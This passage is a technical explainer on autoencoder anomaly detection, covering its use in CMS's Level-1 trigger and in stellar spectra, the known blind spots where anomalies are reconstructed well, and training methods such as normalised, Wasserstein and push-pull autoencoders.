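One demanding use of these anomaly detectors is in the CMS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where protons collide too often for every collision to be stored. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), the first stage of selection, the Level-1 trigger, cuts 40 million events per second to 100,000 and has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep each one. Rejected events can't be recovered. Most of the trigger's algorithms look for patterns that physicists expect, such as an energetic muon, so they could miss a new particle that decays in an unexpected way.

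In 2024, CMS therefore added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to the trigger. AXOL1TL uses a short list of objects the trigger has already identified, such as muons and jets (narrow sprays of particles). CICADA uses a map of the energy deposited in the detector, before the trigger has identified any objects. CMS trained both on an unlabelled mixture of randomly selected collisions. Before AXOL1TL went live, CMS ran it on a copy of part of the trigger that received the same data but couldn't start a recording, as *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023) describes.

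The versions used in 2024 didn't calculate a reconstruction error during selection, because the chips have little time and space for a decoder. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes the scores they used instead. CMS ran only the encoder of AXOL1TL, a variational autoencoder, and used the μ² part of the KL term as the score, which measures how far the code lies from the centre of the prior. For CICADA, CMS trained a full autoencoder, then a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's anomaly score directly from the input. Each detector takes 50 to 80 billionths of a second per event.

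The fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that it caught a larger share of events than the fourth version for most simulated signals, at the same total rate. The fifth version also added a new feature-extraction network, so the change of score may not be the reason for the improvement. Developers were working on a sixth version in 2026.

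AUROC is a poor measure of how well such a trigger works. A trigger that keeps 1,000 of 40 million events per second accepts one in 40,000, so its threshold is at the 99.9975th percentile. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) estimated that, at that rate, AXOL1TL would bring a 46% gain in efficiency over the rest of the trigger for one hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson.

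During 2024, the two detectors selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept. The other algorithms would have kept the rest, more than four-fifths of the total, partly because both detectors favour events with many objects or a lot of energy, which the conventional trigger also tends to select. As a check, CMS plotted the mass of muon pairs in AXOL1TL's events and found clear peaks for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. The rarer Z boson stood out more strongly, as one would hope of an anomaly detector, but this doesn't establish that the detector would catch an unknown particle.

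The scores also shift when the detector's response changes or when more protons collide at once. CMS has to monitor the scores, retrain the networks from time to time and set thresholds that limit the event rate. ATLAS, another experiment at the collider, has been more cautious with its own autoencoder-based trigger, GELATO. Giacalone reports that GELATO's first stage was selecting one event per second, against a target of 500.

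Nobody has yet reported a search for new particles in the events that the CMS detectors selected. Vami (2026) calls this search the next step in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, which also describes a completed search in ordinary CMS data from 2016 to 2018. One of the five methods in the completed search trained a variational autoencoder on the particles in each jet and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. High-mass events tend to have high errors just because they are rare, so a second network adjusted the threshold to the event's mass. CMS kept the most anomalous 1% of events and looked for a narrow peak in their masses.

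This design can tolerate many false alarms because they spread smoothly over the range of masses, but a new particle would add events near one mass. In tests with simulated signals, all five methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal. In the real data, the autoencoder's largest excess was 2.3 standard deviations, and none of the methods found one above 3.

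### Unusual stars

Astronomers have a similar problem with spectra, which record how much light a star emits at each wavelength. Suzuki (2026), in *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra*, compressed each spectrum from 4,563 values to a code of ten numbers. He trained ten networks of the same design, each on a different random selection of 2,000 spectra from a set of 2,770, and applied them to a set of 6,522. He deliberately left rare stars and faulty measurements in the training data. The median reconstruction error was about 0.00016 and the 99th percentile about 0.001, and the worst spectra had errors of 0.002 to 0.003.

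Suzuki then listed the five spectra that each network reconstructed worst and examined four objects from these lists. One was an ordinary cool star with a spurious bump in its spectrum, probably caused by the instrument or the data processing. Two were carbon stars, whose atmospheres are unusually rich in carbon. The fourth was a very red giant in a short-lived late stage of its life. Its spectrum lies at the extreme end of a continuous range in which the library has few examples, so the networks had little to learn from.

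One carbon star was among the five worst-reconstructed stars for all ten networks, but the other was for only three, and several networks reconstructed it fairly well. Suzuki found that one of these networks had been trained on stars with weaker versions of the same features, from which it may have extrapolated. So whether a detector flags a star can depend on which similar stars were in its training data.

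These cases show that the method can find both rare objects and faulty data, but not how often it succeeds. Suzuki doesn't explain three other spectra that appear in at least seven of the ten lists. He also didn't count how many unusual stars had low errors.

### Autoencoders on tables

Neighbouring values in an image or a spectrum are closely related, which gives an autoencoder much to learn. But bank records and medical tables often have only a few dozen columns of different kinds, and simple methods are hard to beat on such data. ADBench (Han et al., 2022) tested 30 detectors on 57 data sets and found that none of the unsupervised ones was statistically better than the rest.

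Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, compared 33 unsupervised detectors on 52 tables and concluded that two of them were enough for such data. Neither uses a neural network. The extended isolation forest splits the data at random and gives higher scores to items that take fewer splits to separate from the rest. The k-nearest neighbours method scores an item by its distance to the most similar examples. Both can catch anomalies that an autoencoder misses, such as the thermometer pair (1000, 1000), which is very far from its nearest neighbour.

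Neural networks did better in the more recent comparison by Li and colleagues, who trained on normal data only. On 47 ADBench data sets, their own method beat 44 others on both AUROC and AUPRC. A method based on diffusion models came second and one based on graph neural networks third. The winning method trains a network to output the negative of its input, and the anomaly score is the length of the sum of input and output. This is a reconstruction error with the sign of the output reversed. The result suggests that reconstruction can work well on tabular data when the training data contain no anomalies, though Li and colleagues were ranking their own method.

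### P-values for flagged items

A detector's users can use held-out normal data to estimate how likely a normal item is to get an error as large as a new item's. If k of n held-out items have an error at least that large, the new item's p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if 4 of 999 held-out items do, the p-value is 0.005. If the new item is normal and comes from the same source as the held-out items, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

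When no clean data are available, people often flag the 5% of items with the highest errors, which produces flags even when there are no anomalies. Applying an ordinary statistical test to the flagged items doesn't solve this, because the detector picked them for being extreme. Among 100 independent normal items, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%.

Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025) correct for this selection in *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*. They measure how far a flagged item lies from the average of the unflagged ones, then calculate the probability of a distance at least that large among data sets in which the detector flags the same items. To make the calculation manageable, they vary the data along a single line, changing only the measured distance. Their networks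 are made of linear pieces, so the line divides into intervals on which the detector's decisions follow from simple inequalities. They check each interval and keep those that produce the same flags.

One test of the method used heart-disease records. Because the group of interest had few records, a network first converted data from two groups of patients into a common form. The autoencoder then flagged the top 5% by reconstruction error. Ordinary p-values confirmed 45% of the false flags in one set of runs and 70% in another, while the corrected p-values confirmed about 5%, as intended.

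The guarantee assumes Gaussian noise whose variances and correlations are known or can be estimated from separate data. It limits only how often the test confirms a normal item as an anomaly, so when anomalies are rare, many of the confirmed flags may still be wrong. The test defines an anomaly as an item whose expected values differ from the average of the unflagged items. If the detector flagged two thermometers in an unusually warm room, the test could confirm them as an anomaly even though their readings agreed perfectly.

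## Why are some anomalies reconstructed well?

Suppose the room with the two thermometers catches fire and both read 100 degrees. The linear network from the first example reconstructs any pair of equal readings perfectly, so the detector raises no alarm, even if all the training readings were between 15 and 25 degrees.

### Beyond the training data

Bouman and Heskes prove that any fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. If the data have mean zero and the columns of U are the first d principal directions, the network outputs UUᵀx. Now take any list c of d numbers and construct the input a = Uc. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so UᵀU is the identity matrix and

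UUᵀa = UUᵀUc = Uc = a

The network returns a unchanged, whatever c is. The distance from a to a training example x is at least the distance from c to Uᵀx, the example's position within the subspace. So a can be made arbitrarily far from the data by choosing c far from all of those positions, and its error is still zero. Normal examples usually vary a little outside the subspace, so their errors are slightly above zero. The anomaly then has a lower score than every training example, and any threshold that flags it also flags all of them. If the data don't have mean zero, the network learns to subtract the mean, and the same argument applies.

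Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear in any region where no unit switches on or off. Bouman and Heskes argue that only a few units are active at the edge of the data, and that moving further out may not switch any others on or off. If none switch, the network keeps computing the same linear function as at the edge. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, along any straight line from the origin, the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes almost linear outside the range of the training data.

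Smooth units can behave in much the same way. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a GELU network kept growing in both directions, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, grows almost linearly on one side and approaches zero on the other. This is presumably because some units in the network grow in one direction and others in the opposite direction.

A linear continuation can be inaccurate. Suppose a ReLU network reconstructs the thermometer pairs perfectly up to 25 degrees and multiplies any further increase by 0.98. It turns (100, 100) into (98.5, 98.5), with an error of 2.25. If the factor is 0.9, the output is (92.5, 92.5) and the error is about 56, which would be easy to detect. The factor depends on how well the encoder and decoder match beyond the data, which the training objective doesn't control.

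To see how large these regions can be, Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU networks, whose code was a single number, on points in a plane. With 100 points from a single Gaussian cluster, they found an area well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the cluster. The low-error areas were even larger for points scattered around a parabola, including in a deeper network with up to 100 units per layer. A sigmoid network trained on the single cluster didn't have this problem, because sigmoid units level off at both ends, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train.

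### Anomalies made from digits

Bouman and Heskes also tested a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code, trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They decoded a grid of possible codes into images and passed each image through the whole network. The code (−4.2, −5.2), which lies outside the area occupied by the training digits, produced an image with a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error of any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times as high. (These errors are probably sums over pixels, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an average couldn't exceed 1.) The image shared some features with the training digits but didn't look like any of them.

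A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, had a similar weak point where the codes of the two digits meet. An image from there mixed features of a 0 and a 1 and had a reconstruction error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training digits.

Decoding a code is an easy way to find images with low reconstruction errors. If the encoder maps the decoded image h(z) back to the code z, the network reproduces the image exactly, whatever it shows. Real digits have far higher errors because a code of two numbers loses much of their detail. The experiment shows that anomalies with very low errors exist, but it doesn't measure how often anomalies from other sources would have them. Some low-error regions are also harmless. One at the edge of the 1s contained diagonal 1s, which are uncommon but normal.

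The failure didn't appear consistently. With some random starting weights and some choices of digits, Bouman and Heskes couldn't easily find a low-error region outside the data. In some runs, a region disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Someone who has only normal data can't tell whether a particular network will fail on future anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching the code space for low-error images before relying on a detector. A grid search is enough when the code has two numbers, but longer codes would need a search guided by gradients.

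### Between clusters

An anomaly can also lie in a gap within the normal data. Suppose normal values form two equally large Gaussian clusters with variance 1, centred on −3 and 3, and a denoising autoencoder is trained on them with added Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. Each cluster then has variance 1.25 in the noisy data. The best denoiser changes its input by the noise variance times the gradient of the noisy data's log density.

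At 4, the cluster around 3 determines almost all of the gradient, which is −(4 − 3)/1.25 = −0.8. The denoiser changes the value by 0.25 × (−0.8) = −0.2 and returns 3.8, with an error of 0.04. At 0, the contributions of the two clusters cancel, so the gradient is zero and the denoiser returns 0, with no error. The error is lower at 0 even though normal values are about 27 times as common near 4.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the density gradient is zero at the lowest points of the density as well as at its peaks. *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2016) notes that an outlier near such a low point can therefore pass as normal, but still considers reconstruction error a reasonable criterion. In the two-cluster example, the blind spot is narrow, since only values between about −0.17 and 0.17 have a lower error than the value 4. At 0.5, the error is 0.16, the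 same as for a normal value two standard deviations from the centre of its cluster.

For data in a plane, the blind spot can be a whole strip between the clusters. Bouman and Heskes found such a strip in a sigmoid network trained on two clusters. The reconstruction error in the strip was lower than for many normal points. Imperfect training can create more blind spots. Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on points along a spiral and found that it had not learned the right corrections farther from the spiral. Such a network can have stable points away from the data. It returns these points unchanged and moves nearby inputs towards them.

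### Simple inputs

Some inputs are easy to reconstruct regardless of the training data. Fading an image halfway towards the average training image halves its deviation from the average at every pixel, so the squared error of a linear autoencoder falls to a quarter, whatever the image shows. A faint anomaly can therefore have a lower error than a normal image with strong contrast.

Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, studied this bias by comparing 40 × 40 pixel images of two kinds of simulated jets. QCD jets start from a light quark or a gluon, and most of their energy falls in a few central pixels. Top jets start from the heavier top quark, whose decay products form three smaller sprays, so their images are more complex.

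Finke and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on 100,000 QCD jets, and it was good at detecting top jets as anomalies. Their summary figures imply an AUROC of about 0.92. When they trained the same design on top jets and tested it on detecting QCD jets, the AUROC fell to about 0.37, which is worse than guessing.

Squared error depends mostly on the brightest pixels. After about 100 passes through the data, the network reproduced the four brightest pixels of a typical jet very well but still ignored most of the dimmer ones. Top jets spread their energy over more pixels, so the network missed more of it. Training on top jets reduced the error on top jets and raised it on QCD jets, but the error on top jets remained higher. Finke and colleagues got the detector trained on top jets to work by brightening the faint pixels, but it still couldn't beat counting the non-zero pixels.

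A detector may catch one kind of anomaly only because it is more complex than the normal data. To check for this, Finke and colleagues suggest repeating each test with the normal and anomalous data swapped. This bias matters in the search for unknown particles, which may not produce more complex jets than known ones. It may also partly explain why the trigger detectors at CMS favour events with many objects or a lot of energy.

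Models that estimate the probability of an input have a similar problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The models were a VAE, a network that predicts each pixel from earlier pixels, and Glow, an invertible network that calculates the probability density exactly. All three gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

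Likelihood can be expressed in bits per pixel value, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood. Glow needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs, 2.39 for house numbers and 0.59 for images of a single colour. As with the jets, the effect depended on which data the model was trained on. When Glow was trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs didn't have a higher likelihood than house numbers.

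Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. To see why this matters, suppose the training data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a Gaussian that fits them perfectly. Its log-density is −x²/8 plus a constant. The average of −x²/8 is −0.5 over the training data, but −0.125 over other data with mean 0 and variance 1, so the unfamiliar data have an average log-density 0.375 nats higher. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image contributed that much, the difference would be 1,152 nats.

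They derived an approximation of this kind for a restricted version of Glow, which also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. In another test, moving all pixels closer to medium grey increased the likelihood of both sets of images. The evidence for VAEs is only experimental.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) later offered another explanation, that the inputs with the highest density may not be typical of the data. For example, if an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all of them are zero. But almost every sample lies about 32 units from that point, so an input of 1,000 zeros would be an obvious anomaly.

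Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to the complexity of the input, which they estimate from the size of the compressed image. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they simplified random noise by repeatedly averaging neighbouring pixels and found that simpler images tended to have higher likelihoods.

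A third explanation is that different sets of images share low-level features, such as edges and smooth areas. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) tested a VAE with several levels of code, trained on CIFAR-10. Using its likelihood to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of only 0.083. A score that relied on the highest level of the code, which holds less fine detail, reached 0.693.

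These explanations are compatible, since a smooth image varies little, compresses well and contains mostly common features. The bias also appears in models that weren't trained on photographs of objects. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports that the likelihood from a VAE trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.982, but single-colour images with an AUROC of only 0.213. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihood in diffusion models, especially the part that comes from low noise levels.

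### Anomalies in the training data

If the training data contain anomalies, the network may learn to reconstruct them. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders did this fairly easily, which made them unusable as anomaly detectors.

One reason is that anomalies can come to dominate the training error. Suppose 1% of the training examples are anomalies with an error of 25, and the normal examples have an error of 0.01. The anomalies then contribute 0.25 to the average error and the normal examples about 0.01, so 96% of the remaining error comes from the anomalies. Further training can reduce the error mainly by fitting them. In the earlier example with 5-degree thermometer faults, the linear network couldn't fit both the temperature and the faults because its code held only one number. A more flexible network with a longer code could fit both.

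An autoencoder may reconstruct an anomaly well even if its training data contains only milder cases, which may be why one of Suzuki's networks reconstructed a carbon star fairly well. However, Finke and colleagues expect a detector to tolerate some anomalies in its training data if they are more complex than the normal examples, because the simplicity bias keeps the anomalies' reconstruction errors high.

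### Does the network learn to copy?

Many papers on defect detection attribute low reconstruction errors on defects to an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy any input. The term comes from *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* by You, Cui and colleagues (2022), who wanted a single network to find defects in 15 kinds of industrial object and material. Their networks reconstructed features, rather than pixels, taken from a pretrained image classifier.

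You et al. trained three standard types of network on normal examples from all 15 categories and measured the AUROC every ten passes through the data. The AUROC rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, while the training error became extremely small. When they converted the reconstructed features back into images, the defects were still there. They point out that even a single linear layer can copy its input this way if its weight matrix becomes the identity.

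When they trained a separate fully connected network for each kind of object, detection kept improving as the training error fell. They concluded that copying the input is easier than learning what 15 kinds of object look like. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) disputes the link between copying and the number of classes, because a plain autoencoder also learned to copy on toy data with just one class.

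Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that the shortcut explanation is wrong for networks with a short enough code. They consider a bottleneck in which one linear layer reduces D numbers to d and another expands them back to D. This bottleneck can copy every input only if the product of its two weight matrices is the D × D identity matrix. That condition gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights, and they conclude that no solution exists if d is less than D/2.

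The product of the two matrices has rank at most d, while the identity has rank D, so copying every input is impossible whenever d is less than D, even if d is more than half of D. Counting equations doesn't reliably prove this, because the equations contain products of unknowns.

This result is consistent with what You and colleagues observed. Their networks reduced 272 numbers at each position to 256, so they couldn't copy every possible input but could still preserve almost everything, including most defects.

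Cai and colleagues also measured how the length of the code affects detection in medical scans. The next table gives the AUROC for two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain MRI scans.

| Code numbers | RSNA (X-ray) | VinDr-CXR (X-ray) | Brain Tumor (MRI) | BraTS2021 (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
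| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Cai and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of information. The code should carry all the information in a normal image and none about a lesion. A code that is too long can also encode the lesion, and one that is too short can't represent normal variation. MRI slices vary more between healthy people than chest X-rays do, so they need a longer code. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods on medical images, also found that the best length differs between data sets. Cai and colleagues chose the best length from the test results, which requires labelled anomalies.

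They acknowledge that even networks with short codes reconstruct some abnormal regions. Bouman and Heskes's digit networks are an extreme case. Their codes had only two numbers, far too few to copy 784 pixels, yet the networks reproduced the constructed anomalies almost perfectly. The thermometer example shows how this is possible. With three thermometers and one code number, d is less than half of D, so the proof by Cai and colleagues applies. A network that returns the average of the three readings can't copy (3, 1, 2), but it returns (100, 100, 100) unchanged.

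Papers on defect detection, including *BoRAD* (2026) and *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026), still treat the shortcut as a central problem. The disagreement is partly about what "shortcut" means. *BoRAD* uses the term for a network that nearly copies its input, reproducing normal and anomalous regions alike. A short code doesn't rule this out for every anomaly.

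## Can training make anomalies harder to reconstruct?

Ordinary training lowers the reconstruction error on normal data but does nothing to raise it on other inputs. Some researchers try to fix this by restricting the codes the decoder can receive, or by training the network to have a high error on inputs unlike the normal data. Others train on damaged normal examples, or have the network reconstruct features from a pretrained image classifier instead of pixels.

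### Restricting the code

Gong, Liu and colleagues proposed the memory-augmented autoencoder in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019). It learns a list of typical codes, called the memory. The network weights each entry by its similarity to the encoder's output, sets small weights to zero, and passes the weighted average of the entries to the decoder. (A vector-quantised autoencoder uses only the nearest entry.)

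The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the average can't lie outside the range of the entries. If the thermometer network has entries for 15, 20 and 25 degrees, its closest reconstruction of the burning room's (100, 100) is (25, 25), an error of 5,625, compared with zero for the linear network. But averaging can still reproduce anomalies that lie between normal groups. If a building keeps its rooms at 18 or 22 degrees, equal weights on the entries for those temperatures reproduce a reading of 20 perfectly.

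Another approach is to score an input by how rare its code is. If the codes of normal rooms have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, the burning room's code is 40 standard deviations from the mean. This score misses anomalies that share codes with normal data. For example, the pair (23, 17) has the code 20, the most common one, although the thermometers' readings differ by 6 degrees.

DAGMM, which Zong, Song and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore combines the code with measures of the reconstruction error. It fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several normal distributions, to these numbers and flags inputs that are improbable under the mixture. This catches both (100, 100), whose code is rare, and (23, 17), whose error is unusually large. However, an anomaly that shares its code with a normal input also gets that input's reconstruction, so a hairline crack that slightly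 changes only a few pixels could still go undetected.

DAGMM trains the encoder and the mixture together, because an encoder trained only to reconstruct may discard information that the detector needs. Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025), in *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, report that joint training seems to beat separate training in the studies they reviewed, but they know of no systematic comparison. Joint training also risks producing an encoder that gives every input the same code. Such an encoder could satisfy the objective of Deep SVDD, a related method that trains an encoder to place normal codes close to a fixed centre. Li and colleagues point out that Deep SVDD avoids this only by restricting the network, for example by removing the constant terms from its units.

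Both designs have weak benchmark results. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) lists results on CIFAR-10, where a detector trains on one class of photographs and has to flag the other nine. The AUROC, averaged over the ten classes, is 0.585 for the memory-augmented autoencoder and 0.544 for DAGMM, compared with 0.690 for a plain autoencoder. The methods probably differ in other ways too, so these figures don't show that the memory or the mixture does harm, but they suggest that neither is enough to make up for other design choices.

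### Raising the error away from the data

Yoon, Noh and Park's normalised autoencoder (2021) turns the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω

Ω is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. Training maximises the probability of the normal examples, or equivalently minimises their average error plus log Ω. Any region with a low error increases Ω, so training now penalises the network for reconstructing inputs that aren't in the data. For the linear thermometer network, exp(−E) is 1 along the whole diagonal, at any room temperature, so Ω is infinite.

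Nobody can calculate Ω for a realistic network, but gradient descent needs only the gradient of log Ω. The gradient of Ω with respect to the network's weights is −∫ exp(−E(x)) ∇E(x) dx. Dividing this by Ω gives the gradient of log Ω, which is minus the average of ∇E over samples from p, because p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Ω. Each training step therefore lowers the error on normal examples and raises it on samples from p, which the network reconstructs well.

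To find these samples, the method starts from a set of points and repeatedly updates each one:

x ← x − λ∇ₓE(x) + √(2λ) ε

The second term moves the point towards a lower error, and the third adds Gaussian noise. In the thermometer example, a point soon reaches the diagonal and then drifts along it. If it drifts to (100, 100), training raises the error there. This process resembles the search for low-error images that Bouman and Heskes recommend, except that it runs throughout training and the network learns from the points found.

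The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, tested this approach on simulated semivisible jets, which are hypothetical sprays of particles, some of which are invisible dark matter. The normal data were jets from collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. Each jet was described by eight features, such as its mass and width. Early in training, a plain autoencoder with a six-number code got better at detecting semivisible jets, but its AUROC then fell to about 0.5 as its error on normal jets approached the minimum. Shortening the code to as few as two numbers didn't help.

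Training the normalised autoencoder could also fail, because its loss is the average error on the normal data minus the average error on the samples. Once the error on the normal data stopped falling, the network kept lowering the loss by raising the error on the samples, until both diverged. The CMS Collaboration stopped this by minimising the log cosh of the difference, which is smallest when the two averages are equal. The AUROC then rose until about the 4,000th pass through the data, but later fell even though the averages stayed equal.

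Samples can have the same average error as the data and still lie far from the data. For example, a thermometer network could have the same error on samples near (100, 100) as on normal rooms near (20, 20). The Wasserstein distance detects this difference because it measures the smallest average distance the samples would have to move to match the data. Here, each reading would have to change by about 80 degrees. The CMS Collaboration found that this distance increased just as the AUROC began to fall, so it could be used to decide when to stop training without labelled anomalies.

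They then trained a network to minimise the distance directly, by backpropagating through all the sampling steps. Training was stable, and detection was best when the distance was smallest. This Wasserstein version matched or outperformed the earlier normalised autoencoders, and worked even when every hidden layer was wider than the input. It also did well when the CMS Collaboration swapped the two kinds of jet, which is the check that Finke and colleagues recommend for simplicity bias.

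The main drawback is that training can take up to ten times as long as for the normalised autoencoder, though the trained detector is no slower to use than a plain autoencoder. It is also unclear how well the method would work on images. With n examples and d features, the error in estimating the Wasserstein distance can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error would take 2⁸ = 256 times as many examples with eight features, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many with 784 pixels. The CMS Collaboration suggests avoiding this problem by averaging the distances between one-dimensional projections of the data instead, but leaves that for future work.

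### Damaging normal examples

Designers can also make their own anomalies by damaging normal examples, then train a network to detect or repair the damage. CutPaste, for instance, pastes a patch of a normal image elsewhere in the same image. Pinon and colleagues object that this works only if the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones, and that nobody knows in advance whether they will.

Adey, Akçay and colleagues, in *Autoencoders Without Reconstruction for Textural Anomaly Detection*, tested a repair network on the five textures in MVTec AD, the standard benchmark for industrial defects. You and colleagues used all 15 of its categories. The benchmark's training images are all free of defects. Adey and colleagues damaged small tiles of these images in eleven ways, including blur, random pixels, lines, coloured rectangles and changes in brightness. They trained the network to output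 the change to each pixel that would repair the tile. At test time, the size of this change is the anomaly score.

Adding the change to the input would give a reconstruction, so the score is still a reconstruction error. But the network can output zero for a normal pixel instead of reproducing details such as carpet fibres, which avoids the errors that blurring would cause on normal textures. The average AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder trained on squared pixel error and 0.93 for the best competing method. In the full-size results for leather, tile and wood, Adey and colleagues report two kinds of failure, glue on tile and liquid on wood.

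### The push-pull loss

A denoising autoencoder learns to move a damaged example towards the original. Yamaç and colleagues add an explicit penalty for staying too close to the damaged version:

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

Here s is a normal example, s̃ is the damaged version, ŝ is the network's reconstruction of s̃, and d is a distance. The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original. The second pushes the reconstruction away from the damaged version until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the damage. The full objective also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on undamaged examples.

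If the damage turns the thermometer pair (2, 2) into (3, 1), the distance between the two is √2, or about 1.41. With α = 1, a network that copies (3, 1) has a loss of 1.41 from each term, or 2.83 in total, while one that returns (2, 2) has a loss of zero. With α = 2, a perfect repair to (2, 2) and an overshoot to (1, 3) both have a loss of 1.41. This does little harm in a detector, since overshooting increases the error on the damaged input. In the tests, α values of 2 or 3 worked best.

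Yamaç and colleagues designed the loss to prevent a failure they call join blindness, which can occur when normal data form several groups. The join is the smallest flat space that contains all the groups. For example, a machine with three sensors might have two modes of operation, one in which only the first and second readings vary and another in which only the first and third do. The normal data then lie on two planes, and their join is the whole three-dimensional space. A deviation in the second and third readings together is an anomaly, but it is also the sum of two normal deviations. A linear network that reproduces both planes must therefore reproduce the anomaly too.

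The opposite failure, meet preference, occurs when the code is too short. The "meet" is the set of directions that all groups share, here the first reading. If each reading has a variance of 1 whenever it varies, and the machine spends half its time in each mode, the overall variances of the three readings are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A linear network with one code number keeps the first reading, which varies most, and loses the other two, so normal changes in those two raise the anomaly score.

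Yamaç and colleagues showed the benefit of a nonlinear network on artificial data. A linear autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.456 with a two-number code and 0.422 with a one-number code, while a ReLU network with a two-number code reached 1.000. Their theory assumes that a network returns whichever of its possible outputs is closest to the input, which a trained autoencoder doesn't necessarily do.

They then repeated Bouman and Heskes's experiment with handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s as normal data and the other digits as anomalies. In some versions, they trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, using the push-pull loss again, and decoded its output back into an image.

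| Network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number code (Bouman and Heskes's design) | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, denoising only | 0.895 |
| Nine-number code, push-pull | 0.897 |
| The same with a second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| The same with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same with masked inputs | 0.929 |

The longer code accounts for 0.027 of the 0.063 total improvement, or about 43%. The push-pull loss alone adds only 0.004, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. It seems to matter more when combined with the other changes, since neither a second autoencoder nor a sparsity penalty helped without it.

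A separate analysis by digit used thresholds that together flagged about 5% of normal digits. The image error caught only 12% of the 1s, while the change the second autoencoder made to the code caught 58%. This autoencoder often turned 1s into 7s. But 87% of the 9s passed both checks, perhaps because they look so much like 4s and 7s.

On CIFAR-10, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 0.690 for a plain autoencoder. On CIFAR-100 it reached 0.689, well below the 0.788 of a method that learns to undo changes to an image. In these tests, Yamaç and colleagues checked the network every 20 training steps and kept the version that did best on validation data containing labelled anomalies. Someone with only normal data couldn't do this. The choice of when to stop training can greatly affect the results, as it did for the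 CMS Collaboration's plain autoencoder.

The improvement was much larger on damaged photographs. Yamaç and colleagues trained several networks on sharp photographs and tested whether the reconstruction error could detect blur, noise, rain and underwater scenes. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels (higher is better).

| Network | Sharp images | Strongest blur | Average AUROC, all damage |
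|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 63.0 dB | 62.7 dB | 0.504 |
| VAE | 27.6 dB | 37.0 dB | 0.452 |
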